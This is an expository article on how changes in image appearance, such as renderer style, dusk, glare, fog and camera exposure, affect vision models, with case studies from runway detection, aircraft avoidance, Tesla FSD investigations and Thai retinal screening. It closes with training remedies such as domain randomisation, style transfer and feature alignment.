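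The count can be misleading for two reasons. First, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box whose IoU drops from 0.51 to 0.49 changes from right to wrong although it has hardly moved, so the tester should also record how far the box or the corners shifted in pixels. Second, images of the same runway are not independent. If 40 of the 60 losses came from a single desert airport, the coin-toss calculation would greatly overstate the evidence that style B is harder in general, and it would be better to count the airports where results got worse and those where they got better.

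### Five renderers and eleven detectors

For runways, the two versions of LARD come closest to this design. The first version separates a change of airport from a change of image source. In one task, Ducoffe and colleagues test a detector on runways that weren't in its training set, using images from the same program that made the training images. In another, they test it on real video frames of runways it was trained on in artificial images. The video frames also differ from the artificial images in shape and resolution, so this second task doesn't isolate style.

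LARD 2.0, which appeared in March 2026, is much larger. Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports in the world and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. Many of these have several runways. The first version excluded such airports, although they handle about 80% of commercial traffic. For each of some 980 runways, the team drew ten random camera positions in each of three distance ranges and rendered every position in all five renderers, which should have given about 30,000 images per renderer. They then removed images taken from inside a hillside, as well as runways whose markings had vanished or whose surface rippled every few tens of metres. About 110,000 images remained, ranging from around 18,000 in Bing Maps to 26,000 in Flight Simulator. A comparison that needs the same position in all five renderers can therefore use at most about 18,000 positions.

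Half of the airports went into the training set and half into the test set. Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors with the same settings. Five were each trained on images from a single renderer, five on images from all but one, and one on images from all five.

| Trained on | Performance on test images |
|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane, poor on every other source, worst on average |
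| ArcGIS only, or Bing Maps only | Each does reasonably well on the other's images, less well on Flight Simulator and Google Earth |
| Google Earth only | Carries over to most other sources, best average of the five single-source detectors |
| Four renderers | Between the single-source detectors and the one trained on everything, and closer to the latter |
| All five | Best on average |

The pattern fits how the programs produce their images. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Google Earth adds three-dimensional buildings and some vegetation to its satellite photographs, so it shares features with both those programs and the flight simulators. X-Plane draws runways from its own models and textures, and Bougacha and colleagues think the detector trained on it learned those textures too closely. Training on more varied images generally helped, with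 one exception. On Flight Simulator images, the detector trained without Google Earth beat the one trained on all the sources.

The X-Plane result is strong because that detector had seen the same airports as the others, from the same planned positions, and could find runways at new airports in X-Plane images. A developer who tested it only on X-Plane images would have had no warning that it did worse on images from other sources.

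The advantage of using all five renderers is harder to interpret because more renderers also meant more images. Each single-source detector trained on roughly 9,000 to 13,000 images and the combined one on about 55,000, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. Training a combined detector on a fifth of the images from each source would separate the two. There was also only one detector per training set, and D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar data. Small differences in the ranking may therefore be luck, though the X-Plane gap is probably too large for that.

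Scoring rules can also change a detector's AP by several points. When several runways are in view, some will lie just outside the ODD, for instance because the aircraft is slightly too far to one side of the approach path. In a separate experiment, Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways inside the ODD. For the same images and predicted boxes, its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.967 when only those runways counted as correct answers and 0.908 when the ones just outside also counted. The detector had found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside the ODD without being trained to, and the scoring rule determines whether these are successes or false alarms. The team's solution is an extended score that counts such a runway as a target only where doing so helps the detector. This score ranks the eleven detectors in the same order as the strict one, but the order often changes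 if every runway just outside the ODD counts. A gap of several points between two published APs may therefore have nothing to do with appearance.

LARD 2.0 covers only clear daylight because Bougacha and colleagues wanted conditions that all five sources could share. Virtual globes cannot simulate clouds or weather and offer little support for night scenes. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) points out that flight simulators can produce night, snow and fog. All the images in LARD 2.0 are artificial, so the experiment doesn't test performance on real video. A detector trained on X-Plane that does badly on Google Earth may well do badly on real video too.

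Changing the renderer also changes a little more than style. If two programs place the same runway corner 3 metres apart, the difference with the camera from the earlier example is less than a pixel at 3 kilometres but nearly 10 pixels at 280 metres, where the approach range ends. Even with corrected labels, the runway appears in a slightly different place in each image, and a camera position near the edge of the ODD can fall inside it in one program and outside it in another. Buildings beside the runway may also appear as raised structures in one image and flat on the ground in another.

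The published results are average scores, so they don't show how many answers changed between renderers. But the dataset and the detectors are public, so anyone could count the changes.

### Is an airport style or content?

*Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues, 2021) changed one factor at a time and found that the airport mattered most. The team, from the aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden, used positions that real Airbus A320s broadcast while landing at Lisbon in January 2021. They rendered 8,000 images from those positions in the flight simulator X-Plane, all at 2 p.m., without clouds, and with the aircraft level and aligned with the runway. They trained two detectors on such images, one using the recorded positions and the other using positions with a small random shift.

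The researchers then tested both detectors on sets in which one factor varied and the rest stayed as before:

- the hour, from 06:30 to 19:00
- the cloud cover, across X-Plane's six categories
- the aircraft's roll, pitch or yaw, with a separate set for each
- the airport, with Paris-Orly or Hamad International in Qatar in place of Lisbon

Performance dropped sharply at Orly, and at Hamad it was a fraction of the Lisbon value. The other factors had far smaller effects. Clouds and time of day mattered more for distant runways, while the aircraft's attitude mattered more for close ones. The result for clouds and time of day fits the haze calculation, in which contrast fades with distance, although the tests included no fog. The team also left out night and had to drop rain because the simulator drew the wrong textures.

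A ranking like this depends on how much the tests change each factor. Every image in the Hamad set shows an unfamiliar airport, but the set with varying hours spreads its times evenly over the day, so most of its images show ordinary daylight not very different from that at two in the afternoon. A test set of only 06:30 images might have produced a much larger drop than the average over the day. A detector trained only on Lisbon also cannot have learned what varies between airports, so one trained on a hundred airports would probably show a smaller effect in the same test. Lindén and colleagues conclude that a developer should add airports before anything else, which seems right for a dataset that starts with one.

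By the definitions used so far, an airport is both style and content. The colour of the soil and the shape of the terminal are style because they can change while the runway's four corners stay where they are. The runway's length, width and slope are content because they determine where its corners fall in the image. A 60-metre-wide runway seen from 4 kilometres looks as wide as a 45-metre-wide runway seen from 3 kilometres, so ignoring style will not help a system that has learned to judge distance from width. A new airport may also have a second, parallel runway, which changes the task because the system must then choose which runway to report.

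The Lisbon experiment doesn't isolate which of the combined changes hurt the detectors' performance. Lindén and colleagues remark that Orly looks more like Lisbon than Hamad does, which hints that the surroundings were responsible. One could test this in a simulator by placing the Lisbon runway in the Qatari desert and the Qatari runway in Lisbon. If the detectors failed on the first and worked on the second, they had been relying on the scenery.

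The team's real images came from ten videos of landings at a single Swedish airport, Stockholm Skavsta. A detector trained on some of the videos and tested on others reached an AP of 78.5 out of 100, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Training it on artificial images first raised the AP to 79.5, but the gain was not statistically significant. Both figures apply only to a runway that was in the training data, and the researchers suspect that artificial images would help more at an unfamiliar one.

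### Spotting other aircraft

Cameras could also help pilots watch for other aircraft. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) used X-Plane to make 72,000 images of another aircraft, called the intruder, split equally among six kinds of cloud, three aircraft types and four American regions. All the images were set on 1 January, between 08:00 and 17:00. One detector was trained on 64,800 of them, covering every condition. Another was trained on 6,944 images set in Palo Alto, California, before 15:00 and with few clouds. Both were tested on the same 7,200 images.

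| AP on test images from | Trained on all conditions | Trained on Palo Alto in fair weather |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 0.865 |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Reno | 0.865 | 0.719 |
| Boston | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| Midday | 0.866 | 0.799 |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 0.657 |
| Scattered clouds | 0.887 | 0.841 |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 0.687 |
| Stratus | 0.783 | 0.684 |

Each row compares the two detectors on the same images. The narrowly trained detector lost 16 points in Boston and 19 in the late afternoon. It was also trained on only about a ninth as many images, but that probably explains only part of the loss, since it lost less than 4 points in Palo Alto. The loss also varied among unfamiliar places and was only 4 points in Oshkosh.

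Comparing rows is riskier, because each row contains different images and mixes all the other conditions. For example, the narrowly trained detector had seen clear skies in training but still did about as badly there as under stratus, which it had never seen. However, three quarters of the clear-sky test images came from the other regions, so the sky may not be the cause. The broadly trained detector was also a little worse in clear weather than under most clouds. Smyers and colleagues suggest that the intruder blends into the terrain when the air is clear, or that clouds give it a paler background to stand out against.

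The narrowly trained detector's AP fell in the late afternoon because it reported more aircraft that weren't there. Its precision dropped from 0.92 at midday to 0.77, while it still found 93% of the intruders, the same as at midday. A test that counted only missed intruders would therefore have shown no effect of the time of day.

Aircraft size and distance mattered more than the weather. The broadly trained detector's AP was 0.98 within 150 metres and 0.71 beyond 500 metres. It was 0.98 for a Boeing 737 and 0.75 for a small Cessna. AP differed by 0.12 between the easiest and the hardest clouds.

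Smyers and colleagues then tested both detectors in a simulated cockpit. In each of 8,640 encounters, two aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically unless one moved away. If the detector detected the intruder, the system obtained the intruder's position and a controller decided whether to climb or descend. Near-collisions still happened in 14.3% of encounters with the broadly trained detector and 16.5% with the narrowly trained one.

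This gap of 2 points is much smaller than the 10-point gap in overall AP. One likely reason is that the system uses the detector only to notice the intruder and gets the position by interrogating the other aircraft, so a badly placed box does little harm. Another is that the detector gets many chances to notice the intruder during one encounter. AP was also a poor guide to the near-collision rate in individual conditions. The broadly trained detector had its lowest AP under stratus, but its near-collision rate was unremarkable there, at 14.2%, and highest under clear skies, at 15.8%.

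Averages can also hide a dangerous combination of conditions. The 288 combinations of cloud, region, hour and aircraft type have 30 encounters each. At the average rate, about four of the 30 would end in a near-collision, and chance could easily produce anything from one to eight. A combination twice as dangerous as the rest would therefore be hard to identify. It is more efficient to let a program search for failures, using each result to choose the next conditions to try.

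Researchers have run such searches on TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the centreline. Taxiing needs closed-loop testing even more than collision avoidance does, because a wrong estimate steers the aircraft to a new position, which changes the next image. An error harmless in a single image can then grow if the light keeps pushing the estimate in the same direction, while a larger but intermittent error may cancel out. According to Smyers and colleagues, X-Plane has also supplied the images for a taxiing dataset, so most of the aviation evidence described here comes partly or wholly from X-Plane, the renderer whose images transferred worst in LARD 2.0.

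### Edited images and retaken photographs

Outside aviation, researchers have long measured robustness by editing photographs. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, applies 75 corruptions to pictures from ImageNet, including noise, blur and changes in brightness. It remains a standard benchmark. Each edited picture differs from its original in only one known way, and anyone can repeat the comparison for free.

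Edited images start from good photographs, but a real camera in bad light may never record the same detail. Baek and colleagues therefore built a dark room with a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps, showed ImageNet pictures on the screen and photographed them again. For their test set, part of a collection called ImageNet-ES, they photographed 1,000 pictures with the lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that four models named correctly.

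| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, a small network | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 54 points, so at least 54% of its answers went from right to wrong. Its average accuracy across the manual settings was higher, even though some of those settings ruined the picture (in the worst few, its accuracy was about 5%). Automatic exposure may have performed unusually badly here because a glowing screen in a dark room is not a typical scene. The two largest models were slightly more accurate with automatic exposure than on average across the manual settings, and they lost far less accuracy overall.

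At the best camera setting, shown in the last column, ResNet-50 was within about 6 points of its accuracy on the original images, so photographing a screen does not by itself lower accuracy much. Most of the loss came from exposure. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, which a camera in use couldn't do, and no single setting works in all conditions. With the same manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by up to 18 points.

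A model can become much better at handling edited images without becoming any better at handling real changes of exposure. When Baek and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on heavily edited copies of its training images, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but went from 49.6% to 49.1% on the photographs in ImageNet-ES. When they instead replaced half of the training images with photographs from the dark room, accuracy rose to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES but only to 51.8% on ImageNet-C. This second network was trained on photographs taken with the same camera and screen as the test photographs, so its gain doesn't prove that it would cope with another camera.

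ImageNet-ES has gaps, several of which Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A screen gives off its own light, whereas most objects reflect it, and a flat picture casts no shadows under the lamps. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. According to *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), the follow-up reuses the same 1,000 test pictures, so researchers can compare screen and paper directly. Prints bring back the problem Yuan and colleagues found, where accuracy depended heavily on print size and zoom.

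Neither kind of test can predict how much performance a landing system would lose. In both, the model names a subject that usually fills much of the frame, while a landing system must locate the corners of a runway that is only a few pixels wide at 6 kilometres. Neither test includes kilometres of hazy air in front of the camera. Because the screen in the dark room was still, that test also leaves out motion blur, one of the main problems with a slow shutter. At a quarter of a second, one of the settings that Baek and colleagues used, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would travel more than 17 metres while the shutter was open, and any vibration would blur the image further. Testing exposure properly on an approach would require several cameras side by side on the same aircraft, each with different settings, recording the same runway at the same moment.

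## What has been seen in flight tests and in service?

Evidence from real operation reflects conditions that rendered images and edited photographs leave out, such as a camera mounted under a wing, a setting sun and a driver's level of attention. These conditions tend to vary together, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to the appearance of the image.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

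On 31 March 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean tested a landing system based on neural networks at three airports in Florida, with observers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on board. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and the flights. The FAA published it, but its authors worked for Daedalean and their conclusions aren't FAA policy. The flights tested a 2021 prototype, so the results are historical.

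The aircraft was a Cessna 182 with a 12-megapixel camera under its right wing, taking six pictures a second. The second of the system's two networks measured the runway's shape in a crop of 128 by 128 pixels. The camera exposed each picture for at most 5 milliseconds to limit motion blur. At 35 metres per second, a plausible approach speed for a light aircraft, the Cessna would move less than 20 centimetres in that time. The short exposure made the pictures darker than the scene looked to the pilots.

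Daedalean designed the system for daylight, with visibility above 4 kilometres and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. It was meant to give guidance from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) before the runway. The team flew 18 test approaches over two flights, and both flights ended with a landing back at Melbourne.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Flown in the test | Light | Result |
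|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Clear, early afternoon | Guidance on all four, with brief losses during deliberately sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Clear, early afternoon | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Low sun, severe glare | Guidance on all three |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Dusk, then after sunset | Guidance, but starting later as the light faded |
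| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | One in daylight, one in low light | Worked in daylight, did not engage in low light |

Most of the problems were unrelated to appearance. The system lost the runway in sharp turns because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Guidance failed on two of seven approaches to unfamiliar runways, both to Vero Beach 12L, where a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Someone who knew only the failure count might have blamed the unfamiliar scenery. On the first approach to 12R, the system underestimated distance and height because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway and its two ends.

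The seven approaches to Sebastian 23 are the closest thing in the test to a matched comparison, because the aircraft, camera, networks and runway stayed the same while the light faded. Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out on the first approach. That distance then shrank but stayed above 1 nautical mile. At 35 metres per second, the crew would have had about 58 seconds of guidance on the first approach and at least 37 on the later ones. The approaches made during and after sunset were outside the ODD, so the loss of range on them doesn't mean the system failed to meet its design.

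Balduzzi and colleagues describe the guidance as still useful on the last of these approaches, when the runway was barely visible in the images. They also report that, according to the FAA pilots, the system did not detect a runway in the evening that the pilots could see. The scene was therefore bright enough for a human eye, but the camera may have captured too little light with such a short exposure. Showing the recorded frames to people who were not on the flight would help determine whether the camera or the network was at fault.

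The three successful approaches in glare are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed on 63% of such approaches would still succeed on three in a row about 5% of the time. AVweb (2022), which carried Daedalean's press release, described the flights as showing robust performance under challenging conditions. That is generous, given the small number of approaches and what the FAA pilots said.

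### What the recorded images add

Balduzzi and colleagues had more than 200,000 hand-labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. To check coverage, they divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found at least one image in about 700. The empty boxes were mostly positions too dangerous to fly. This check did not measure variety in appearance, and they found that the images also had too little bad weather, no desert and no runways wider than 50 metres. They concluded that the data were not complete enough.

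They also measured errors on images held out from training. The second network estimates six quantities, including the distance in pixels from the near end of the runway to the point where its edges would meet if extended. The network also gives a margin around each estimate, and the true value should fall within it about 68% of the time. The table shows results from partway through training.

| Held-out images | Median error in pixels | Share of errors within the margin |
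|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 76% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 80% |
| New approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 27% |

The first row looks good partly because some of its images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was more than ten times as large, and the network's margins were much too narrow. Balduzzi and colleagues say the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways. They later left one runway out of a calculation of expected performance because the errors there were too biased, so the calculation doesn't cover the kind of runway where the network did worst.

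The flights seem to have gone better than this table suggests, since the system gave guidance on five of seven approaches to runways that were not in its training data. But the flight results can't be compared directly with the table, because they are tracks checked against satellite positioning, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, while the table gives pixel errors in single images. In flight, a filter also smoothed the estimates over time. Vero Beach was not in the training data, but the team had collected about 20,000 training images on the same coast, so its surroundings were not as new to the system as the runway itself.

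The team blurred small squares of the image one at a time to see which parts the network used to compute the position. The position changed most when they blurred the runway's corners, its edges or the horizon, but at Buochs the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer. The test covered only one approach at each of three airports, all in the training data, so it doesn't rule out that the network used scenery elsewhere.

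The system's OOD detector was unfinished and switched off during the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated it afterwards on recordings. It combines four copies of the second network and rejects an image when their predicted uncertainty is too high. At the chosen setting, it accepted about 96% of crops that contained a runway, and about 99% of the crops it accepted contained one. The runway crops it rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. The OOD images in this test were crops of other things that the first network had mistaken for runways, so the result is good evidence that the detector can catch false detections but almost no evidence about glare or dusk.

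### Airbus and the move into darkness

Airbus had begun collecting images from airliners by then. In its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, it fitted a test aircraft with cameras, other sensors and computers. A team at Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley, trained a network to find the runway for that aircraft, according to the centre's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*. When Airbus ended the project in 2020, it announced that it had flown more than 500 test flights, about 450 of them to gather video.

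*Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* (Stoschek, 2025), the more recent account, is a slide presentation by Acubed's head of AI and autonomy, so it gives the developer's own view. Acubed starts with images from real flights and adds synthetic ones to fill out the ODD and then extend it. One example is landing guidance at dusk and at night in Phoenix, Arizona. The data in the slides are labeled as illustrations of the principle, and there are no measured results.

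Using synthetic images makes sense because real flights leave large gaps. Stoschek points out that 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of airports, so video from ordinary traffic would mostly show the same few runways. But a developer that uses synthetic images mainly where real ones are scarce will also have the fewest real images for checking performance there. A detector trained on synthetic images of dusk could do well on similar images but fail at a real airport, just as the X-Plane detector in LARD 2.0 did poorly on images from other sources. Developers could check for this by testing the detector on a modest set of real dusk landings kept out of training.

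Few results from later flights are public. The FAA returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). As its title indicates, the paper is about how to argue that such a system is safe enough for the most critical functions, rather than how well it performs in flight.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

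Cars encounter real weather far more often than test aircraft do, and regulators sometimes investigate their failures publicly. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

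Since 2021, Tesla's FSD has relied entirely on cameras. A runtime monitor, which Tesla calls a "degradation detection system", should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, alleges that this monitor sometimes fails to detect the degraded state and alert the driver appropriately. The agency accepts that glare and fog can impair a camera, but it is concerned that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA also knows of cases in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it.

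Tesla has responded with software updates. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that, according to one analysis, an update to the monitor would have affected only three of the nine crashes then under investigation. The company has been more confident in public. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

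NHTSA was not satisfied and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that this stage typically precedes a recall. NHTSA also suspects that more such crashes have occurred than Tesla has reported.

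The July letter contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August 2026. NHTSA asks how many training images for the monitor showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the monitor was right and wrong. It asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A monitor that detects glare correctly doesn't help much if the driver overlooks the warning. NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect, so the suspected mechanism remains an allegation.

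### Rejected images in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known field study of a medical vision model. It followed software from Google in eleven Thai clinics, where nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye and the software checked the images for damage caused by diabetes. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to judge.

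Poor lighting was a major cause. Bright light makes the pupil shrink, so less of the camera's flash reaches the back of the eye and the photograph comes out dark. Most of the clinics had no dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses had always worked in these conditions, but lighting became a serious problem only when software began to reject the photographs.

Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some patients lost a day's work this way, even though their eyes might have been healthy. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and grew frustrated when the software rejected images they thought they could read themselves. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel.

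The loss of availability includes only the rejected images that the model would have judged correctly, so the 21% doesn't measure it. To measure that loss, someone would have to run the model on the rejected images anyway and compare its answers with a specialist's.

A larger Thai study had better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine sites. The software was 94.7% accurate at recognising sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked the images, so it can work well in ordinary clinics. About 32% of patients were referred, but this figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so we can't tell how many people still had to travel because of a bad photograph.

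### Why crash reports rarely isolate appearance

Low sun causes glare in the camera, dazzles the driver who is supposed to take over, and often coincides with the evening rush. Fog hides the road from both camera and driver and changes how everyone else drives. A crash in these conditions could have happened because the model misread the image, the image contained too little information, the alert came late, or the driver reacted slowly. Tesla also changes its software frequently, so NHTSA has to ask which version each car was running.

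The images that could distinguish between these causes seldom become public. Daedalean put videos of its test approaches online, but a manufacturer under investigation has good reasons not to release its footage. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of the crashes and a reconstruction of what the driver saw on the display. The rules allow Tesla to request confidential treatment for much of this material, so outside researchers may never see it.

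Crash reports also leave out the journeys on which nothing happened. Suppose that a driver assistance system had been involved in 100 crashes, nine of them in poor visibility. If 2% of its mileage was in poor visibility, the crash rate there was

(9 / 2) / (91 / 98) ≈ 4.8

times the rate in clear conditions. If the share was 10%, the ratio falls to about 0.9, so the system would have crashed slightly less often in poor visibility. The same nine crashes support opposite conclusions, depending on a number that the reports don't contain. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it would still need to know how much of that mileage was in fog, dust or glare. The Thai researchers could calculate a rejection rate because they had counted every image, including those that caused no trouble.

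Even a correct crash rate would not isolate the effect of appearance. Drivers may switch the system off when fog thickens, so that the mileage includes only milder fog, or they may watch the road more closely and prevent crashes the system would have caused. A more direct test would run the recorded video through the same software, then run video of the same stretch of road on a clear day. If the software detected the pedestrian or the car ahead only in the clear video, poor visibility would be the likely cause. As with haze, investigators would still have to check that the obstacle was visible in the original recording.

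## Can training make a model less sensitive to appearance?

A developer whose detector fails at dusk can add images taken at dusk, edit existing ones, or change the loss function. Each remedy assumes something about how the images in use will differ from those in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls these assumptions untestable, because the developer can only find out whether they were right once the model is in use.

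### Adding variety

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation between style and label from the training data. In the two-feature example, the camera agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. If each camera took half of the pictures with runways and half of those without, the camera would carry no information about the label, and the best classifier would use content alone. However, accuracy on the original test set would fall from 96% to 84%, which would make the remedy look like a failure.

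Real images of rare conditions are expensive to collect and label. *Style Transfer with Diffusion Models for Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation* (Chigot, Ghrib and colleagues, 2025) notes that labelling a single street scene pixel by pixel takes a person about 90 minutes. A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can label its images automatically, and its users can move the sun or change the camera.

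Domain randomisation takes this idea furthest. For every simulated image, the program chooses colours, textures, lighting and camera settings at random, often well beyond what looks realistic. If the runway is grey in one image and green in the next, colour no longer helps the model find it. Researchers hope the model will then treat real asphalt as one more variant. This only works for the properties that the program varies. If it randomises the sky and the grass but always paints the same crisp threshold stripes, the detector may depend on the stripes and fail on a runway where they have worn away.

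Realistic images don't remove this problem. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator for landing approaches and warn that a small average difference between simulated and real images doesn't prove that the simulated ones cover the variation that matters. For example, a simulator could produce thousands of realistic noon images without producing any with a low sun. Their measure uses a pretrained encoder to check whether simulated coastal, mountain, desert and urban airports resemble real ones of the same kind at each stage of the approach. They don't offer it as a safety threshold, and it can't replace testing the detector on real images.

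### Editing the training images

Augmentation means randomly editing training images without changing the correct answer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. The more the developer varies the brightness, for example, the less the model can gain from using it. With luck, the edits stop the model from relying on a cue that would have failed later.

A developer could, for example, use the haze equation from earlier to add haze to clear rendered images, because the renderer can output the distance to every pixel. But adding too much haze can create new spurious cues. With a visibility of 3 kilometres, haze and rounding erase a runway 6 kilometres away, yet the label still lists its four corners. Training on such images rewards the network for predicting the corners from the nearby ground or from where runways usually appear in the frame.

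Robustness to image edits may also not carry over to the variation that real cameras produce. Baek and colleagues found that training on heavily edited images helped with edited test pictures but not with photographs taken at different exposures.

Style transfer makes edits that imitate real images. A common building block is adaptive instance normalisation, which gives the features of a simulated image x the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a real image y:

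x′ = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a feature has mean 80 and standard deviation 10 in the simulated image, and mean 110 and standard deviation 20 in the real one. A value of 90 becomes 130, because each is one standard deviation above its image's mean. The pattern stays the same while its overall level and contrast change.

If the real image is mostly sky, however, the sky dominates these averages and alters the look of the road. Chigot and colleagues therefore calculate the averages separately for each class of object, so that road in the new image takes its appearance from road in the real one. They generate the new image with a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise step by step. Their method keeps the original features where the two images match poorly, which by default means the worst-matching quarter of positions. They tested it by turning video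 game scenes into realistic street scenes, including scenes with fog, rain, snow and night.

Style transfer assumes that the content of an image does not move, which is a much stricter requirement for runway corners than for street scenes. Stable Diffusion, a model used for style transfer, works on a compressed grid in which each cell stands for about 8 by 8 pixels. A runway that appears 13 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away spans fewer than two cells, so the model might redraw its edge a pixel or two away from the label. Developers should compare the corner positions before and after the transfer. On runways, Lindén and colleagues found that first training on simulated images helped in all their experiments, but that style-translated images did not help in general.

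### Matching features between simulated and real images

Feature alignment leaves the images alone and changes what training minimises:

L = L_det + λ · L_align

L_det is the usual detection loss, which is high when boxes are wrong. L_align measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two domains, and λ sets the weight of this difference. When λ = 0, the developer is just training on a mix of images from both domains. When λ is very large, the network can minimize the total loss by making its features the same for every image, which aligns the domains perfectly but makes detection impossible.

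One method, CORAL, matches the mean and covariance of the features. With s for simulated and r for real images, we can write its loss as

L_align = ‖μₛ − μᵣ‖² + ‖Cₛ − Cᵣ‖²

where μ is the vector of average features and C records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Another method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a second network to tell from the features which domain an image came from, and trains the main network to make that impossible. Both can use images without labels from one of the domains, which is useful when recordings at dusk are plentiful but nobody has marked the corners.

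Matching the domains only makes sense if they contain the same mix of scenes. If half of the simulated images show night and all of the real ones show day, a feature that responds to runway lights averages 0.5 in the simulated set and 0 in the real set, which adds 0.25 to L_align. Suppressing the feature removes this penalty, but the detector needs that feature at night. Similarly, if the distances to the runway differ between the two sets, alignment may weaken features that measure the runway's size.

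### What helped a runway detector at night

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, published in October 2025 by a team from Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-Supaero, tests added data and alignment on real runway images. The team had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and made 10,000 more, covering 199 airports, in a commercial flight simulator. They tested on 400 real images, half taken by day and half at night, from eight airports not used in training. The table gives AP out of 100.

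| Trained on | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day images | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Real day images and simulated images, half of them at night | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| The same images, with feature alignment | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Adding simulated images to the training data nearly tripled the detector's night score, although the data included no real images of runways at night. The gain is large, even for a test with only eight airports, but the detector still scored 23 points lower at night than by day.

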